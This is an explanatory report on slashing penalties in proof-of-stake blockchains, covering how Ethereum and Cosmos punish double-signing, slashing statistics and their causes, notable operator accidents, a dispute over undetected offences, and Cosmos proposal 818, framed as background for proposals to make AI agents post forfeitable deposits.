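# The track record of slashing penalties in proof-of-stake networks, and its lessons for AI agents

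## How slashing works

Slashing is a penalty that some blockchains impose on the accounts that run them. A blockchain is a ledger of payments and other records, copied across many computers, with no bank or company to decide which entries count. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators decide, which are accounts whose owners have locked up cryptocurrency as a deposit, or stake. When someone proves that a validator broke one of a few specified rules, the network destroys part of that stake and usually expels the validator. Cosmos, a family of networks built from common software, has used slashing since 2019, and Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, since 2020. Their record now also interests people outside cryptocurrency, because some proposals would make AI agents post deposits that they would forfeit for misbehaviour.

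### Why signing twice is a problem

A validator proposes blocks, which are batches of new entries, and votes on the blocks that other validators propose. It signs each proposal and vote with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the validator's public key. This work is automatic, but a person or company, called the operator, maintains the machine that holds the key. On Ethereum, one operator may run thousands of validators.

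Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, one validator proposes a block and a committee of other validators votes on it. Every validator votes once per epoch, which is 32 slots. According to *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024), a block becomes final after about 12.8 minutes. By then, validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed it, and a shop or an exchange can treat its payments as settled.

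Suppose a customer sends 100 coins to an exchange in one block, and sends the same coins to another of her own accounts in a rival block for the same position in the chain. The network can keep only one of these blocks. If enough validators sign both, some users will have a ledger in which the exchange holds the coins, while others will have one in which the customer still does, and both ledgers will have a full set of valid signatures. If the exchange pays out dollars based on the first ledger and everyone else then uses the second, the exchange has paid for coins it doesn't have.

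Rival blocks can also appear by accident when messages travel slowly. In proof of work, the older system that Bitcoin uses, a miner who wants to extend both branches has to divide its computing power between them. In proof of stake, signing a block takes almost no computing power, so a validator can easily sign both, which creates the "nothing at stake" problem. A validator that signs both branches collects its reward whichever one wins, while a validator that picks one may pick the loser. If every validator signs both, the branches keep growing, and an attacker who wants to revive an abandoned branch will find many signatures already on it.

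In 2014, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published an early proposal for penalizing anyone who signs both branches of a fork. He called it Slasher "to express its harshly punitive nature", according to *Slashing*, a chapter of eth2book, Benjamin Edgington's handbook to Ethereum. The two contradictory signatures are enough proof for the network to take the signer's deposit.

### Ethereum: from two signatures to a forced exit

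Ethereum slashes validators for three acts. One is proposing two different blocks for the same slot. The other two concern votes, and they need a little more explanation. Each vote points from a source checkpoint, a block at an epoch boundary that validators have already accepted, to a later target checkpoint. It also carries the voter's choice of the newest block. Two different votes with the same target epoch make a double vote. A surround vote is a pair in which one vote's span encloses the other's. In the code that eth2book's *Part 3* reproduces, the condition is

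source₁ < source₂ and target₂ < target₁.

A validator that votes from checkpoint 10 to 11, and also from 9 to 12, has cast a surround vote. The first vote helps make checkpoint 10 final. The second spans the first, and enough votes like it could advance a rival branch that excludes a final block, even if no one voted twice for the same target. Some lists include a fourth offense, voting for different newest blocks with the same source and target, but the code treats that as a double vote. Validators are not slashed for being offline. Ethereum only deducts small sums for missed votes.

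Suppose an operator has one validator with 32 ETH of stake. The main machine freezes, so the operator starts a backup that holds the same key. The main machine then recovers, and both machines vote in the same epoch. One has received a block that the other has not, so they send the network contradictory votes signed with the same key.

Any computer that follows the network can spot a pair of conflicting votes, though searching the votes of more than a million validators takes some effort. Ethereum relies on volunteers for this, and only one of them needs to find the pair. The finder passes the two votes on, and the validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes them in it and collects a reward. The software has a provision for giving seven-eighths of that reward to the finder, but it is unused because, as eth2book explains, a proposer could copy the report and claim to have found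 the pair. A block has room for 16 reports of double proposals but only one report of conflicting votes, though that one can cover many validators if they all signed the same two votes.

Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which sets out the rules of that upgrade in code, the first stage of slashing happens in a single step. The network marks the validator as slashed, starts its exit and blocks withdrawal of its stake for at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. It adds the validator's balance to a running total of recently slashed stake. Then it deducts 1/4,096 of the balance, or about 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH. The proposer's reward is the same fraction, so at this stage the money only moves from the offender to the proposer.

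That first deduction used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists it as roughly 0.25 ETH at launch, 0.5 ETH after the Altair upgrade and 1 ETH after Bellatrix, and many descriptions still give 1 ETH as the current figure. Edgington had argued for abolishing it, saying its only visible effect was to punish small stakers for setting up their machines badly.

The waiting period now costs a lone offender more than the initial deduction. For 36 days the network charges the validator for missing every vote, whatever its machine does, and Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts that charge at about 0.05 ETH. On day 18 the network also applies a correlation penalty, which grows with the amount of other stake slashed around the same time and is close to zero for a lone validator. The operator in the example therefore loses a little under 0.06 ETH, less than 0.2% of the stake, plus the rewards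 an active validator would have earned. The slashed validator cannot rejoin, but its owner can withdraw the remaining ETH and start a new one.

### Cosmos: jail and the tombstone

Networks in the Cosmos family penalize validators for two offenses, double-signing and downtime. On the Cosmos Hub, the first of these networks, a validator loses 5% of its stake for double-signing and 0.01% for downtime. Other networks that use the same software can set their own percentages. A 5% penalty on a 32 ETH deposit would be 1.6 ETH, more than 25 times what a lone offender now loses on Ethereum.

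For downtime, the software counts how many of the most recent blocks lack the validator's signature. If a validator must sign at least 5% of the last 10,000 blocks, for example, it can miss 9,500 of them without penalty. If it misses one more, the network takes a small fraction of its stake and puts it in jail, where it can neither vote nor earn rewards. After a set time, the operator can send a message to release it.

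A validator that double-signs is tombstoned, or permanently removed. Its operator may start a new validator with new keys, but has to win back its delegators, the token holders who had assigned their stake to the old one. According to Cosmos's documentation, this rule replaced a milder one, partly to simplify bookkeeping. Under the earlier design, a double-signer could return after two days in jail. Because evidence of an offence can surface up to three weeks later, the software might have had to track 11 overlapping periods for each validator. Permanent removal made this tracking unnecessary.

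The same rule also penalizes a tombstoned validator only once, however many blocks it double-signed before the evidence arrived. The designers had honest mistakes in mind, and give the example of a misconfigured signing device that re-signs a batch of old blocks. Without the cap, one wrong setting could cost a validator 5% many times over.

Slashing takes the same percentage from delegators as from the validator's operator. If a validator holds a million tokens and its operator owns 50,000 of them, a 5% slash burns 2,500 of the operator's tokens and 47,500 of the delegators'. Delegators can't avoid the loss by asking for their money back after they hear of the offense, because their stake can still be slashed during the unbonding period, the wait between a withdrawal request and the payment. On Cosmos, this wait is three weeks by default. Without it, a validator could double-sign and withdraw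 its deposit before anyone reported it. Ethereum has a shorter wait for validators in good standing, which can be slashed until about 27 hours after they leave, according to eth2book.

### Accountable safety

These rules are designed to provide accountable safety. If the ledger ever splits into two final versions, anyone can prove that validators with at least a third of the stake broke the rules, and nobody can produce such a proof against a validator that followed them.

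Suppose the total stake is 300 million coins and a block needs votes backed by more than 200 million to be approved. Approving two conflicting blocks then takes votes backed by more than 400 million coins. Only 300 million are staked, so validators holding more than 100 million must have voted for both blocks, and anyone can read their signatures.

Whether slashing applies depends on what counts as a deviation. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of Tendermint, the voting protocol that Cosmos networks use, defines accountability as tracing a deviation to the validators responsible, with evidence that any party can verify, and without ever blaming a correct validator. It adds that conduct no rule forbids is not a deviation, even when it defeats the purpose of the protocol. On Ethereum, for example, Sarenche and colleagues describe how a single proposer could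 threaten to leave out the votes of validators that refuse to abandon the previous block. Validators that refused would lose part of their reward, so the threat could succeed and undo recent blocks that are not yet final. The proposer need not break any protocol rule, and slashing would not penalize anyone involved.

Tendermint itself also has a gap, because the arithmetic above assumes that both sets of votes belong to the same round of voting. If a round fails, validators try again, and a validator that has committed to one block may switch only after seeing that two-thirds of the voting power has moved to another. Switching without that justification is called "amnesia", and it can split the ledger if enough validators do it. Amnesia doesn't require signing two votes in the same round, and the votes look the same as those of a validator that switched for good reason. Tendermint does not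 punish it because the signatures alone can't prove it. Ethereum avoids this problem by including the source checkpoint in every vote, so two signed votes can expose a surround vote.

### Honest mistakes and false accusations

The operator with the frozen machine committed an accidental offence. The operator did not mean to attack anything, but the validator signed two conflicting votes, and the proof is sound. A false accusation would be a penalty on a validator that never signed them. Both cause a well-meaning operator to lose money, but accountable safety rules out only false accusations. It protects operators whose validators followed the rule, regardless of what the operators intended.

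A false accusation of double-signing can succeed only if someone forges a signature or the program that checks the evidence has a bug. If a thief steals a validator's key and uses it to sign two conflicting messages, Cosmos and Ethereum both treat this as a real offence, even though the operator has done nothing. No computer on the network can tell the thief's signature from the owner's. Both networks also penalise double-signing caused by faulty client software, the program an operator uses to run a validator. An operator may install the recommended version, follow every instruction and still be guilty, because the rule applies to what the validator signs.

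Downtime penalties do not come with the same assurance, because no signature can prove that a validator was absent. The only evidence is that its votes are missing from the chain. In Tendermint, the next proposer decides which votes to include in its block once it has more than two-thirds of them, and Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that a single proposer can permanently keep a correct validator's vote out of the chain. Triggering the penalty would take a good deal of coordination, since proposers would have to keep omitting the validator's votes over most of a long window. Still, a false accusation of downtime is possible in principle, which seems a good reason to keep the fine at 0.01%.

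### Networks that run without automatic slashing

The large networks Cardano, Avalanche and Algorand all launched with no rule that destroys stake. On Avalanche, a validator that spends too much time offline loses its reward but gets its whole deposit back.

Solana's developers have been trying to introduce slashing for years. Meanwhile, the network has relied on "social slashing": if some validators attack the network, the others can agree to restart it from an amended ledger that removes the attackers' stake. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, by the Solana infrastructure company Helius, reports that no validator had lost stake this way when it was published. Even the validator behind an outage in September 2022 kept its stake. Its main and spare machines had run at the same time and produced conflicting blocks under one identity. Ethereum would have slashed a validator for this, which is almost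 exactly the accident described above.

Solana's plan for automatic penalties has two parts. *SIMD-0204* (St. John, 2024), written for Anza, a developer of Solana's software, describes the first. Anyone can submit two conflicting pieces of a block signed by the same validator to an on-chain program, which checks them and stores the result but takes no money. A second proposal, SIMD-0212, would add the penalties. It was still under discussion in July 2026, according to Everstake's *Is Slashing Coming to Solana?* (2026). On 21 October 2026, Solana replaced its voting system with Alpenglow. Helius' *Alpenglow*, updated since the switch, still describes slashing as a future change. Validators now pay an admission fee of 0.8 SOL (Solana's currency) per epoch, which the network burns. The fee doesn't depend on how they behave.

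Some of the unsolved questions are about timing. A Solana validator can request its stake back, commit an offence while the network still counts its votes, and withdraw before a report arrives. As a remedy, Helius discusses an extra cooldown of roughly two to four days, during which the stake would carry no votes but could still be slashed. SIMD-0212, as proposed, would also allow the reverse problem, nicknamed "desperado". A validator that had just lost its entire stake would keep voting with full weight until the epoch ended, though further slashing could no longer deter it.

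## How often Ethereum validators are slashed, and why

Ethereum slashed 573 validators between December 2020, when its proof-of-stake chain launched, and June 2026, according to Rated's running total, *Slashings*. About a million validators were active for much of that time, so slashing is rare. Slashings often come in clusters because one mistake can hit dozens of validators at once, and mistakes at three companies produced more than a third of the total.

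### The count and its trackers

The news site ForkLog put the total number of slashed Ethereum validators at 226 in February 2023. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counted 248 by 15 May that year, 230 for votes and 18 for block proposals. Consensys, which develops Ethereum software and runs validators, reported 414 in February 2024. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, using data from the research group MigaLabs, put the total at 525 in September 2025.

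Counts of slashed validators sometimes differ between trackers. In September 2024, MigaLabs listed 438, while two popular explorers (websites for looking up blockchain records) listed 439. MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024) traced the difference to errors in the explorers. Beaconscan included a validator that was still active and had never been slashed. Beaconcha.in listed two validators twice, although the network can slash a validator only once. One of the two was counted again because its votes also appeared in a report against another validator.

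A larger gap appeared a year later, when Cryptonewz (2025) reported fewer than 500 slashings in the same week that CryptoSlate reported 525. The two figures would be consistent if only CryptoSlate's included the 40 validators that the network had just slashed in one day.

### Rates per validator and per mistake

The slashing rates below are estimated per validator-year, which is one validator active for one year. This assumes that the number of active validators rose in a straight line from about 21,000 at launch to the 572,497 that Grandjean and colleagues counted in May 2023, then to Consensys's figure of 916,000 in February 2024, and has averaged one million since.

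| Period | Validators slashed | Validator-years | Slashed per 10,000 validator-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to May 2023 | 248 | 0.73 million | 3.4 |
| May 2023 to February 2024 | 166 | 0.56 million | 3.0 |
| February 2024 to June 2026 | 159 | 2.33 million | 0.7 |
| Whole period | 573 | 3.62 million | 1.6 |

Over the whole period, a validator had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of being slashed in a given year, or 1.6 per 10,000. The weakest assumption in this estimate is the constant count of one million validators. Using 1.2 million, the number Cryptonewz gives for September 2025, lowers the overall rate to 1.4 per 10,000.

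The rate has fallen a lot since early 2024. The biggest accidents came earlier, but the rate also falls if we exclude the largest case in each period, which leaves three rates of roughly 2.4, 1.2 and 0.5. Better software and more experienced operators would both produce such a fall, and we can't separate their effects using only the totals.

Rated lists 151 "discrete slashing events", or about 27 a year, with an average of 3.8 validators slashed in each. That is 0.4 events per 10,000 validator-years, compared with 1.6 slashed validators.

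The two rates differ because one operator's validators share machines, settings and staff, so their risks of being slashed aren't independent. At the average rate, a company with 1,000 validators should expect to have 0.16 of them slashed a year. That could mean one validator about every six years or 40 at once every 250 years, and a company that plans for the first would be unprepared for the second.

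The figure of 151 only approximates the number of mistakes, because Rated counts each day on which the network slashed anyone as one event. Two unrelated accidents on the same day therefore count as one, and an accident that runs past midnight counts as two. Splitting accidents at midnight may explain why the same page gives 77 as the most validators slashed in one incident, though the Swiss company Bitcoin Suisse had nearly 100 slashed in under two hours in 2023.

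These averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators in October 2026 after a security incident. This was a voluntary exit, not a slashing, but it involved about 30 times as many validators as Ethereum had slashed in its whole history, all managed by one company.

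### Which operators get slashed

Six operators account for 302 (53%) of the 573 slashings on Rated's list. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, has the most, with 108. The median date of Kraken's slashings is February 2021, so they seem to include those of the 75 validators of Staked, a company that Kraken later bought. Bitcoin Suisse has 99, and Ankr, which rents out blockchain infrastructure, has 50. The other three have between 11 and 20 each.

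Size alone doesn't explain which operators are slashed most. Binance runs about 77,000 validators and Coinbase about 63,000, roughly three times as many as Kraken, but neither is among the 15 most-slashed operators, all of which have at least five slashings.

Solo stakers, who run validators with their own money and usually at home, account for 227 of the slashings, or 40%. Their share of all validators is probably much smaller. In May 2023, Grandjean and colleagues found 7,855 owners with a single validator each, which is 1.4% of the validators then active. Many solo stakers have more than one validator, and Rated may have classed some unidentified companies as solo stakers, but correcting for both would have to change the figures a great deal to make the two shares equal.

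Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 slashings since launch, but only one in the two years to June 2026. In those two years, solo stakers had 62 and operators with 100 to 1,000 validators, the group that includes Ankr, had 50. Large companies had their expensive accidents early and have since avoided them, which is some evidence that operators can learn to prevent slashing.

### One key on two machines

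Validators are usually slashed because two machines sign with the same key, as in the earlier example of the frozen machine. Kiln's *Ethereum anti slashing strategies* describes the same accident at a company, when a spare set of machines comes online while the main set is still running. Migrations can cause it too.

Suppose an operator moves a validator from an office computer to a rented server. The operator copies the key to the server, sees that the server is voting, and shuts down the office computer without deleting its copy of the key. A week later someone restarts that computer, and its validator software starts automatically. Both machines now read the same public schedule and prepare to vote in the same slot.

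An operator who runs the same keys on two machines may not be slashed at first, because machines that have received the same blocks sign identical votes, and sending the same vote twice breaks no rule. But if a block reaches one machine late, the two votes differ and the validator can be slashed. Each validator votes about nine times an hour, so an operator who has duplicated 100 keys produces more than 900 pairs of votes in an hour, and only some of them need to differ for slashings to begin.

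Proposing a block is riskier than voting, because two machines that assemble a block separately will almost never produce the same one. But Grandjean and colleagues estimated that a validator proposed a block only about once every two and a half months in 2023, and it would have cast about 17,000 votes in that time. This is probably why votes account for 93% of the slashings they found.

Operators keep spare machines because a validator loses money while it is offline, but the loss is small. On the 2023 figures in Grandjean and colleagues' paper, a missed vote cost a validator about 0.00001 ETH in lost reward and roughly the same again as a penalty, which adds up to about 0.0045 ETH per day offline. A slashing at that time cost a little over 1 ETH, as much as being offline for eight months. These numbers are consistent with ForkLog's advice that operators turn everything off if something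 looks wrong and come back when the cause is clear.

Even specialists make mistakes that get validators slashed. In May 2023, MigaLabs finished an experiment on Prater, a test network whose coins have no value, and shut down the machines involved, planning to move the validators to a single machine for maintenance. The next day the network began slashing them, about 584 in all, according to MigaLabs' *Obol* (2023). That is more validators than Ethereum's main network has slashed since it began.

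### What slashing protection can and cannot prevent

Client software includes a slashing-protection database that records what each key has signed. Before signing a new message, the client checks this record and does not sign if the message would conflict with an earlier one.

A simple version stores only two numbers for each key, the highest source and the highest target it has voted for. If the last vote went from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 11, the client rejects any new vote with a target of 11 or lower, which rules out double votes. It also rejects any vote with a source below 10, which rules out the surround vote from 9 to 12. These checks can also block some harmless votes, but the penalty for a missed vote is small.

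Everstake's *What Validators Do to Prevent Slashing in Ethereum* describes an accident that the database prevents on a single machine. A validator votes, and then a network fault moves its node to a different branch of the chain. A short power cut restarts the client, which prepares to vote again for the same epoch, this time based on the new branch. Unless the database on disk shows that it has already voted, the client signs a second, conflicting vote.

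The database can't prevent the more common accident, because it only records what its own machine signed. In the migration example, neither the office computer nor the server has a record of what the other signed, so each can pass every check even though their signatures together are an offence.

An operator can leave the default protection on everywhere and still commit a slashable offence by running the same key twice. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) overlooked this when it argued that such an offence shows that the operator has switched off the protection or customized the software, as Staked had.

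One remedy is to copy the record along with the key and make sure that the old machine can never start again. Another is a doppelgänger check, in which a newly started client waits a few epochs before voting and checks the network for votes signed with its own key. If it finds any, it doesn't start voting. This catches a forgotten machine that is still running, but it can fail if two copies start together, since neither votes during the check.

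Large operators can send every signing request through one shared service with one record. Consensys uses one such program, Web3Signer. Keeping the record correct is difficult when thousands of validators depend on it. Fraser Brown, a co-founder of the key-management company Cubist, told DL News in *Ethereum stakers ‘terrified’ of slashing* that "databases are actually kind of hard", and that a company with many validators needs one that works across all its locations. Brown was selling a product that does this, but the point is sound. The record is again incomplete if a second machine can reach the key without going through the shared service.

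### Three large accidents

On 2 February 2021, Ethereum slashed 75 validators run by Staked, a company that then ran about 9% of all stake on the network. Staked had spent six weeks making changes so that a larger share of its validators' votes would succeed and earn rewards. It tried the changes on a small "canary" group before extending them to more validators, according to TokenPost's *Staked Updates Post-Mortem Of ETH2 Slashing Event*.

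One of the changes disabled the saved slashing-protection record in Prysm, the client software that Staked used. Staked's explanation mentions the "persistence" of the database, which suggests that the software lost its record of past votes when it restarted. According to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021), Staked admitted that the performance gains "weren't worth the additional risk". The penalties totaled about 18 ETH, then worth $30,000, and Staked promised to repay its customers in full. It also changed its procedure so that a new machine could not use validator keys until it had caught up with the chain.

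By The Block's figure, the company had enough stake for about 8,000 validators, so the fault affected less than 1% of them. The gradual rollout may have limited the damage, though the canary test had not caught the problem. Such a test can easily miss a fault that appears only after a restart at the wrong moment.

Bitcoin Suisse had the largest accident on record, in November 2023, when nearly 100 validators it had just deployed were slashed over almost two hours. Each lost about 1 ETH, for a total of nearly $200,000. They were slashed for signing conflicting messages, though DL News wrote that they had tried to publish "incorrect data".

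The company did not immediately respond to DL News' questions, and its case is much less well explained than the other two. Duplicated keys could explain why new validators began signing contradictory messages soon after deployment, but so could a faulty signing record. The incident was also long compared with one a month earlier, when the network began slashing validators that the company Launchnodes ran for the staking pool Lido. Launchnodes took the affected machines offline within ten minutes of the alert, according to Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023), and lost 20 validators.

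Ankr's accident is the best documented. On 10 September 2025, it affected validators that used software from SSV Network, which divides a validator's key among several operators so that no single machine can sign alone. Four operator accounts held the key shares for this group of validators. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), its monitoring detected the slashings at 13:17 UTC, and by 13:25 its staff knew that all the validators belonged to one group. They reached Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the machines at 13:45. By then Ethereum had slashed, or was about to slash, 39 validators.

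Two hours later Ankr confirmed the cause. During maintenance, its staff had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV's system. The SSV machines had each signed correctly, and their logs contained no double-signing, but the second copy was signing too. Dividing a key among machines prevents double-signing only if no one also runs the complete key elsewhere.

The cause was unclear at first. The affected validators carried labels naming SSV and two other staking companies, Allnodes and StakeFi, so a fault in shared software seemed possible. EthStaker, a community for people who run validators, later attributed the slashings to operator error in a notice and told others that they didn't need to act.

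The network had slashed one other validator about an hour and a half before Ankr's. SSV's logs contained only one of that validator's two conflicting votes, so the other must have come from elsewhere. Cryptonewz connects the case to validators that had moved from Allnodes two months earlier, and reports that investigators suspected a leftover duplicate of the validator. If they are right, a migration can cause a slashing long after the operator considers the move finished.

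### Were they all accidents?

In April 2023 a validator was slashed for deliberately signing conflicting blocks in an attack on MEV-Boost, an add-on that lets proposers obtain ready-made blocks from specialist builders. This contradicts Consensys's statement in February 2024 that, as far as it knew, operational errors had caused every slashing up to then.

"Nearly all" is a more defensible claim, but published explanations cover only part of the record. Those from Staked, Ankr and Lido cover 134 slashings, less than a quarter of the total. Solo stakers have little reason to publish a post-mortem when they lose one validator. On-chain evidence can't settle the matter because it doesn't show intent.

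A better argument is that the offenders had little to gain. An attacker needs validators with at least a third of the stake to finalize two conflicting blocks. Bitcoin Suisse's accident, the largest so far, involved about 0.01% of validators. Signing two votes for the same epoch doesn't earn a second reward either. It's hard to see why anyone with a few validators would sign twice on purpose, except perhaps as an experiment or to harm the validators' owner.

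Conflicting block proposals are different because a proposer who can replace one block with another may be able to steal from the people whose payments are in the original block. But Grandjean and colleagues found only 18 of these proposals up to May 2023. An appendix by He and Li lists 16 that took place by August 2021, when there were no payments to steal because Ethereum's proof-of-stake blocks did not begin to carry ordinary payments until more than a year later. The April 2023 attack is one of the other two.

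Another sign that the 16 early cases were accidents is that eight of them came from validators with nearby registration numbers, all within about ten hours in December 2020. Validators registered together usually get nearby numbers, so one operator's faulty setup probably caused all eight.

### A dispute over undetected offences

All these figures cover offences that someone reported. In 2022 He and Li claimed that most offences had gone unreported, which would have made the official count nearly meaningless. They took beaconcha.in's records from launch to 1 August 2021 and searched for pairs of conflicting votes. They found 144 that the network had punished and 478 that it had not, so that

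478 / (478 + 144) ≈ 77%

of the voting offences had apparently escaped. Of the 478, 404 were double votes and 74 were surround votes. None were double proposals.

He and Li inferred that many offenders were not being caught, although their abstract allowed that the explorer might have a bug. The inference was plausible, because conflicting votes are harder to find than double proposals and the volunteers who search for them earn almost nothing. Validators tend to notice double proposals because they have to examine new blocks anyway, and every double proposal in He and Li's list was reported in the next slot.

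Paul Hauner, a developer of the client software Lighthouse, checked one of the 478 cases in a note with the same title as the paper. According to the paper, validator 5942 had cast conflicting votes that appeared in blocks 1,267,818 and 1,267,822. Hauner downloaded both blocks from a computer that followed the network directly, rather than from beaconcha.in. Blocks combine many validators' signatures into one, so he wrote a tool to list the validators behind each combined vote.

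Validator 5942 was on the list for the first block but not for the second. Beaconcha.in showed its supposed second vote in entry 85 of that block, but the block had only 48 entries. The website gave the correct number but displayed 128 entries. Hauner also reported that some other votes from beaconcha.in had invalid signatures, and concluded that the offences were probably "phantom" votes that the validators had never cast.

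He and Li's follow-up, *Don't Trust, Verify*, reached the same conclusion about all 478 apparent unpunished offences, finding that the explorer had recorded them in error. Their first paper had contained a small warning sign, because it gave a total of 156 slashings but listed 15 for proposals and 144 for votes, which add up to 159. MigaLabs later found two validators from this period listed twice on beaconcha.in, which could explain part of the difference.

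The correction removes the evidence for a large hidden backlog. It doesn't prove that the network catches every offence, because a search of recorded votes can't find an offence if one of the two votes never reached the chain or the explorer. Ethereum quickly slashes the offenders it does catch. Grandjean and colleagues found that 81% of slashings came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence.

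## Slashing in Cosmos and Polkadot, and votes to cancel it

Ethereum has no procedure for cancelling a slashing. Cosmos networks and Polkadot, a separate family of blockchains, let token holders or their representatives vote on changes to the ledger. These votes have several times spared validators that had actually broken a rule.

### Double-signing and downtime on Cosmos

The Cosmos Hub first slashed a validator for double-signing around the start of July 2019. Lutsch (2019), in *A Comprehensive Guide to the Chorus Validator Infrastructure*, attributed the double-signing to a misconfiguration and ruled out an attack or a stolen key. The validator and its delegators lost 5% of their stake.

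It was still the only case when the Hub was nine months old. In *Cosmos Validator Slashing History*, a thread on the Hub's forum, Dubya asked how realistic the risk was, and another member replied that an average validator could expect to be slashed less than once in ten years. The Hub had 100 validators, so nine months gave 75 validator-years, and a rate of once in ten years would have produced seven or eight slashings. The reply was reasonable, but a single case would fit any rate from once in 13 years to once in 3,000 years.

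The Cosmos Hub's rate of one slashing in 75 validator-years is about 80 times Ethereum's, but comparing the two is misleading because a company usually runs only one validator on the Hub, while a large company on Ethereum runs thousands. The Hub seems to have no public running total of slashings like the one Rated keeps for Ethereum, so most of what we know about its later record comes from disputed cases.

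Downtime penalties are more common and much smaller than penalties for double-signing. kjnodes' *Validator Slashboard*, a tracker for several Cosmos networks, lists six on the Saga network up to March 2026 and none for double-signing. The two in 2024 took 0.01% of the validators' stake, or 4,806 coins, worth $162 in March 2026. The four since July 2025 took nothing, because Saga had cut the penalty to zero. Its penalty for double-signing is now zero too, although the standard Cosmos software would still expel the offender.

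Other networks have kept a penalty for double-signing but dropped the one for downtime. Initia takes 5% of a validator's stake for double-signing, according to kjnodes. Noble takes 100%, but each validator on its list had a voting power of only 1, so there was probably little stake to take. Up to April 2025, kjnodes recorded six cases of downtime on Noble and no double-signing. These networks still jail validators for downtime, for between one and ten minutes. Jailed validators lose rewards, which gives operators a reason to stay online even without a fine.

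### The tombstone cap

Under the tombstone cap, a Cosmos validator loses 5% of its stake only once, however many blocks it double-signed. Cosmos' *Concepts* explains that the designers added the cap because they thought non-malicious faults were likely in the network's early days. Downtime needs no such cap, because the network jails a validator as soon as it misses too many blocks, and a jailed validator can't commit the offence again until its operator releases it.

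The cap limits the loss of stake, but tombstoning can cost an operator more than the slash does. In the earlier example, a 5% slash took 2,500 tokens from an operator that owned 50,000 of the million tokens staked with its validator. If staking pays 10% a year and the operator takes a 5% commission on its delegators' rewards, it was earning 4,750 tokens a year from them. It loses that income until it can attract delegators to a new validator. This helps explain why slashed operators ask voters to undo the tombstone as well as the slash.

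### Proposal 818

In August 2023, holders of ATOM, the Cosmos Hub's currency, voted on whether to slash two validators for double-signing on another blockchain, Neutron. Under an arrangement called Replicated Security, the Hub's validators also ran other networks, called consumer chains, and received part of those networks' fees. Validators who double-signed on a consumer chain could lose their stake on the Hub.

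The Hub's software could not yet check evidence from a consumer chain, and some validators feared that a chain running malicious code could send fake reports against them. Informal Systems, which built the feature, therefore required a vote before any such slash. It expected voters to reject a slash only if the report was obviously fake.

In July, Neutron advised validators to install a new version of its software, believing that this would not disturb the network. On 1 August, machines running the old and new versions disagreed about which transactions were valid, and the chain stopped, according to Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill*.

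Validators then hurried to upgrade. Two of them, Pupmos and Citizen Cosmos, deleted a file that is supposed to stop the software from double-signing, and both double-signed. Tremback (2023), in *818 Post Mortem*, written for Informal, put their combined share of voting power at around 0.2%, whereas an attack would have needed at least 33%. Tremback had no doubt that the double-signing was an accident, but thought that validators who followed best practices would have avoided it, even in a rush.

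More than a week later, someone searching the records on their own Neutron machine noticed the conflicting signatures and submitted proposal 818. The final count in Cosmos Hub's *Punish Equivocation on Neutron by Pupmos and Citizen Cosmos* (2023) was 70.46% No, 16.72% Yes, 11.39% Abstain and 1.43% "No with veto", a stronger form of No. Turnout was 54.18% of the staked ATOM.

The proposal could not have slashed anyone even if it had passed. It had to give the block height, or position in the chain, of the offence on the Hub, but its author entered the height on Neutron. Tremback called this an understandable mistake and blamed Informal's instructions, which did not set out the steps clearly. The software also accepted the number without checking whether it was plausible.

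Voters seem to have opposed the slash anyway. On the second day of voting, Blockworks reported that almost 91% were against, with turnout at about 14%. Tremback's account of the error came out on 17 August. The final share against was lower, at 81% of those who took a side.

Informal decided against submitting a corrected proposal because too much time had passed. On the Hub, delegators get their stake back three weeks after they ask for it, and a vote takes two weeks, so someone has to detect the offence and submit a proposal within seven days to penalise every delegator before any can withdraw. Proposal 818 came nine days after the offence. Voting therefore ended on 24 August, two days after delegators who had asked for their stake on the day of the offence could have withdrawn it. A second vote would have ended later still, and Tremback warned that the remaining delegators would have paid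 more to make up for those who had left.

The slash would probably have taken much less than the roughly $2.3 million estimated in a tweet that LOA Labs quoted in *Prop 818 Discussion*. Judging from the turnout figures, about 263 million ATOM were staked, so two validators with a combined 0.2% of the voting power had about 526,000. A 5% slash would have taken about 26,000 ATOM, worth a little over $200,000 at the trading price of roughly $8 to $9.

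### Forgive first or slash first?

The simplest argument for leniency was that no attack had occurred. A validator gains nothing by double-signing alone, and two small validators could not have created a valid rival block. Some forum participants also blamed Neutron for the confusion over its upgrade, and one noted that few validators had much experience with consumer chains.

Avril Dutheil, Neutron's founder, gave a more practical reason. Dutheil told Blockworks that validators value their ATOM stake more than helping a consumer chain restart, so they will be cautious if a restart can get them slashed. A stopped chain needs its validators to come back quickly, but those who wait for others to go first are the least likely to double-sign.

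The case for punishment was that the Hub would have slashed the same validators automatically for double-signing on the Hub itself. Consumer chains had been promised the Hub's level of protection under Replicated Security, and the proposal described itself as the first test of that promise. One forum member also wanted slashing to encourage careful work. Operators had long been advised to use separate signing programs with extra protection, and this member thought standards had slipped badly.

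David Rodriguez, an analyst at Blockworks, argued for always slashing validators who double-sign, whatever their intent, since nobody can write intent into the code. In Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing*, he suggested slashing the two validators first and then voting to bring them back, perhaps with compensation from Neutron. His colleague Ren Yu Kong proposed moving slashed tokens to a community-owned wallet, where a committee could still decide to return them.

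Informal had set up the vote to catch false accusations, but voters used it to forgive an accidental offence. During the debate, one forum member wrote that the meaning of "false positive" seemed to be shifting to include real double-signing without malice. Tremback later accepted that this was a valid view of the vote, and that Informal should have settled the vote's purpose before anyone needed it.

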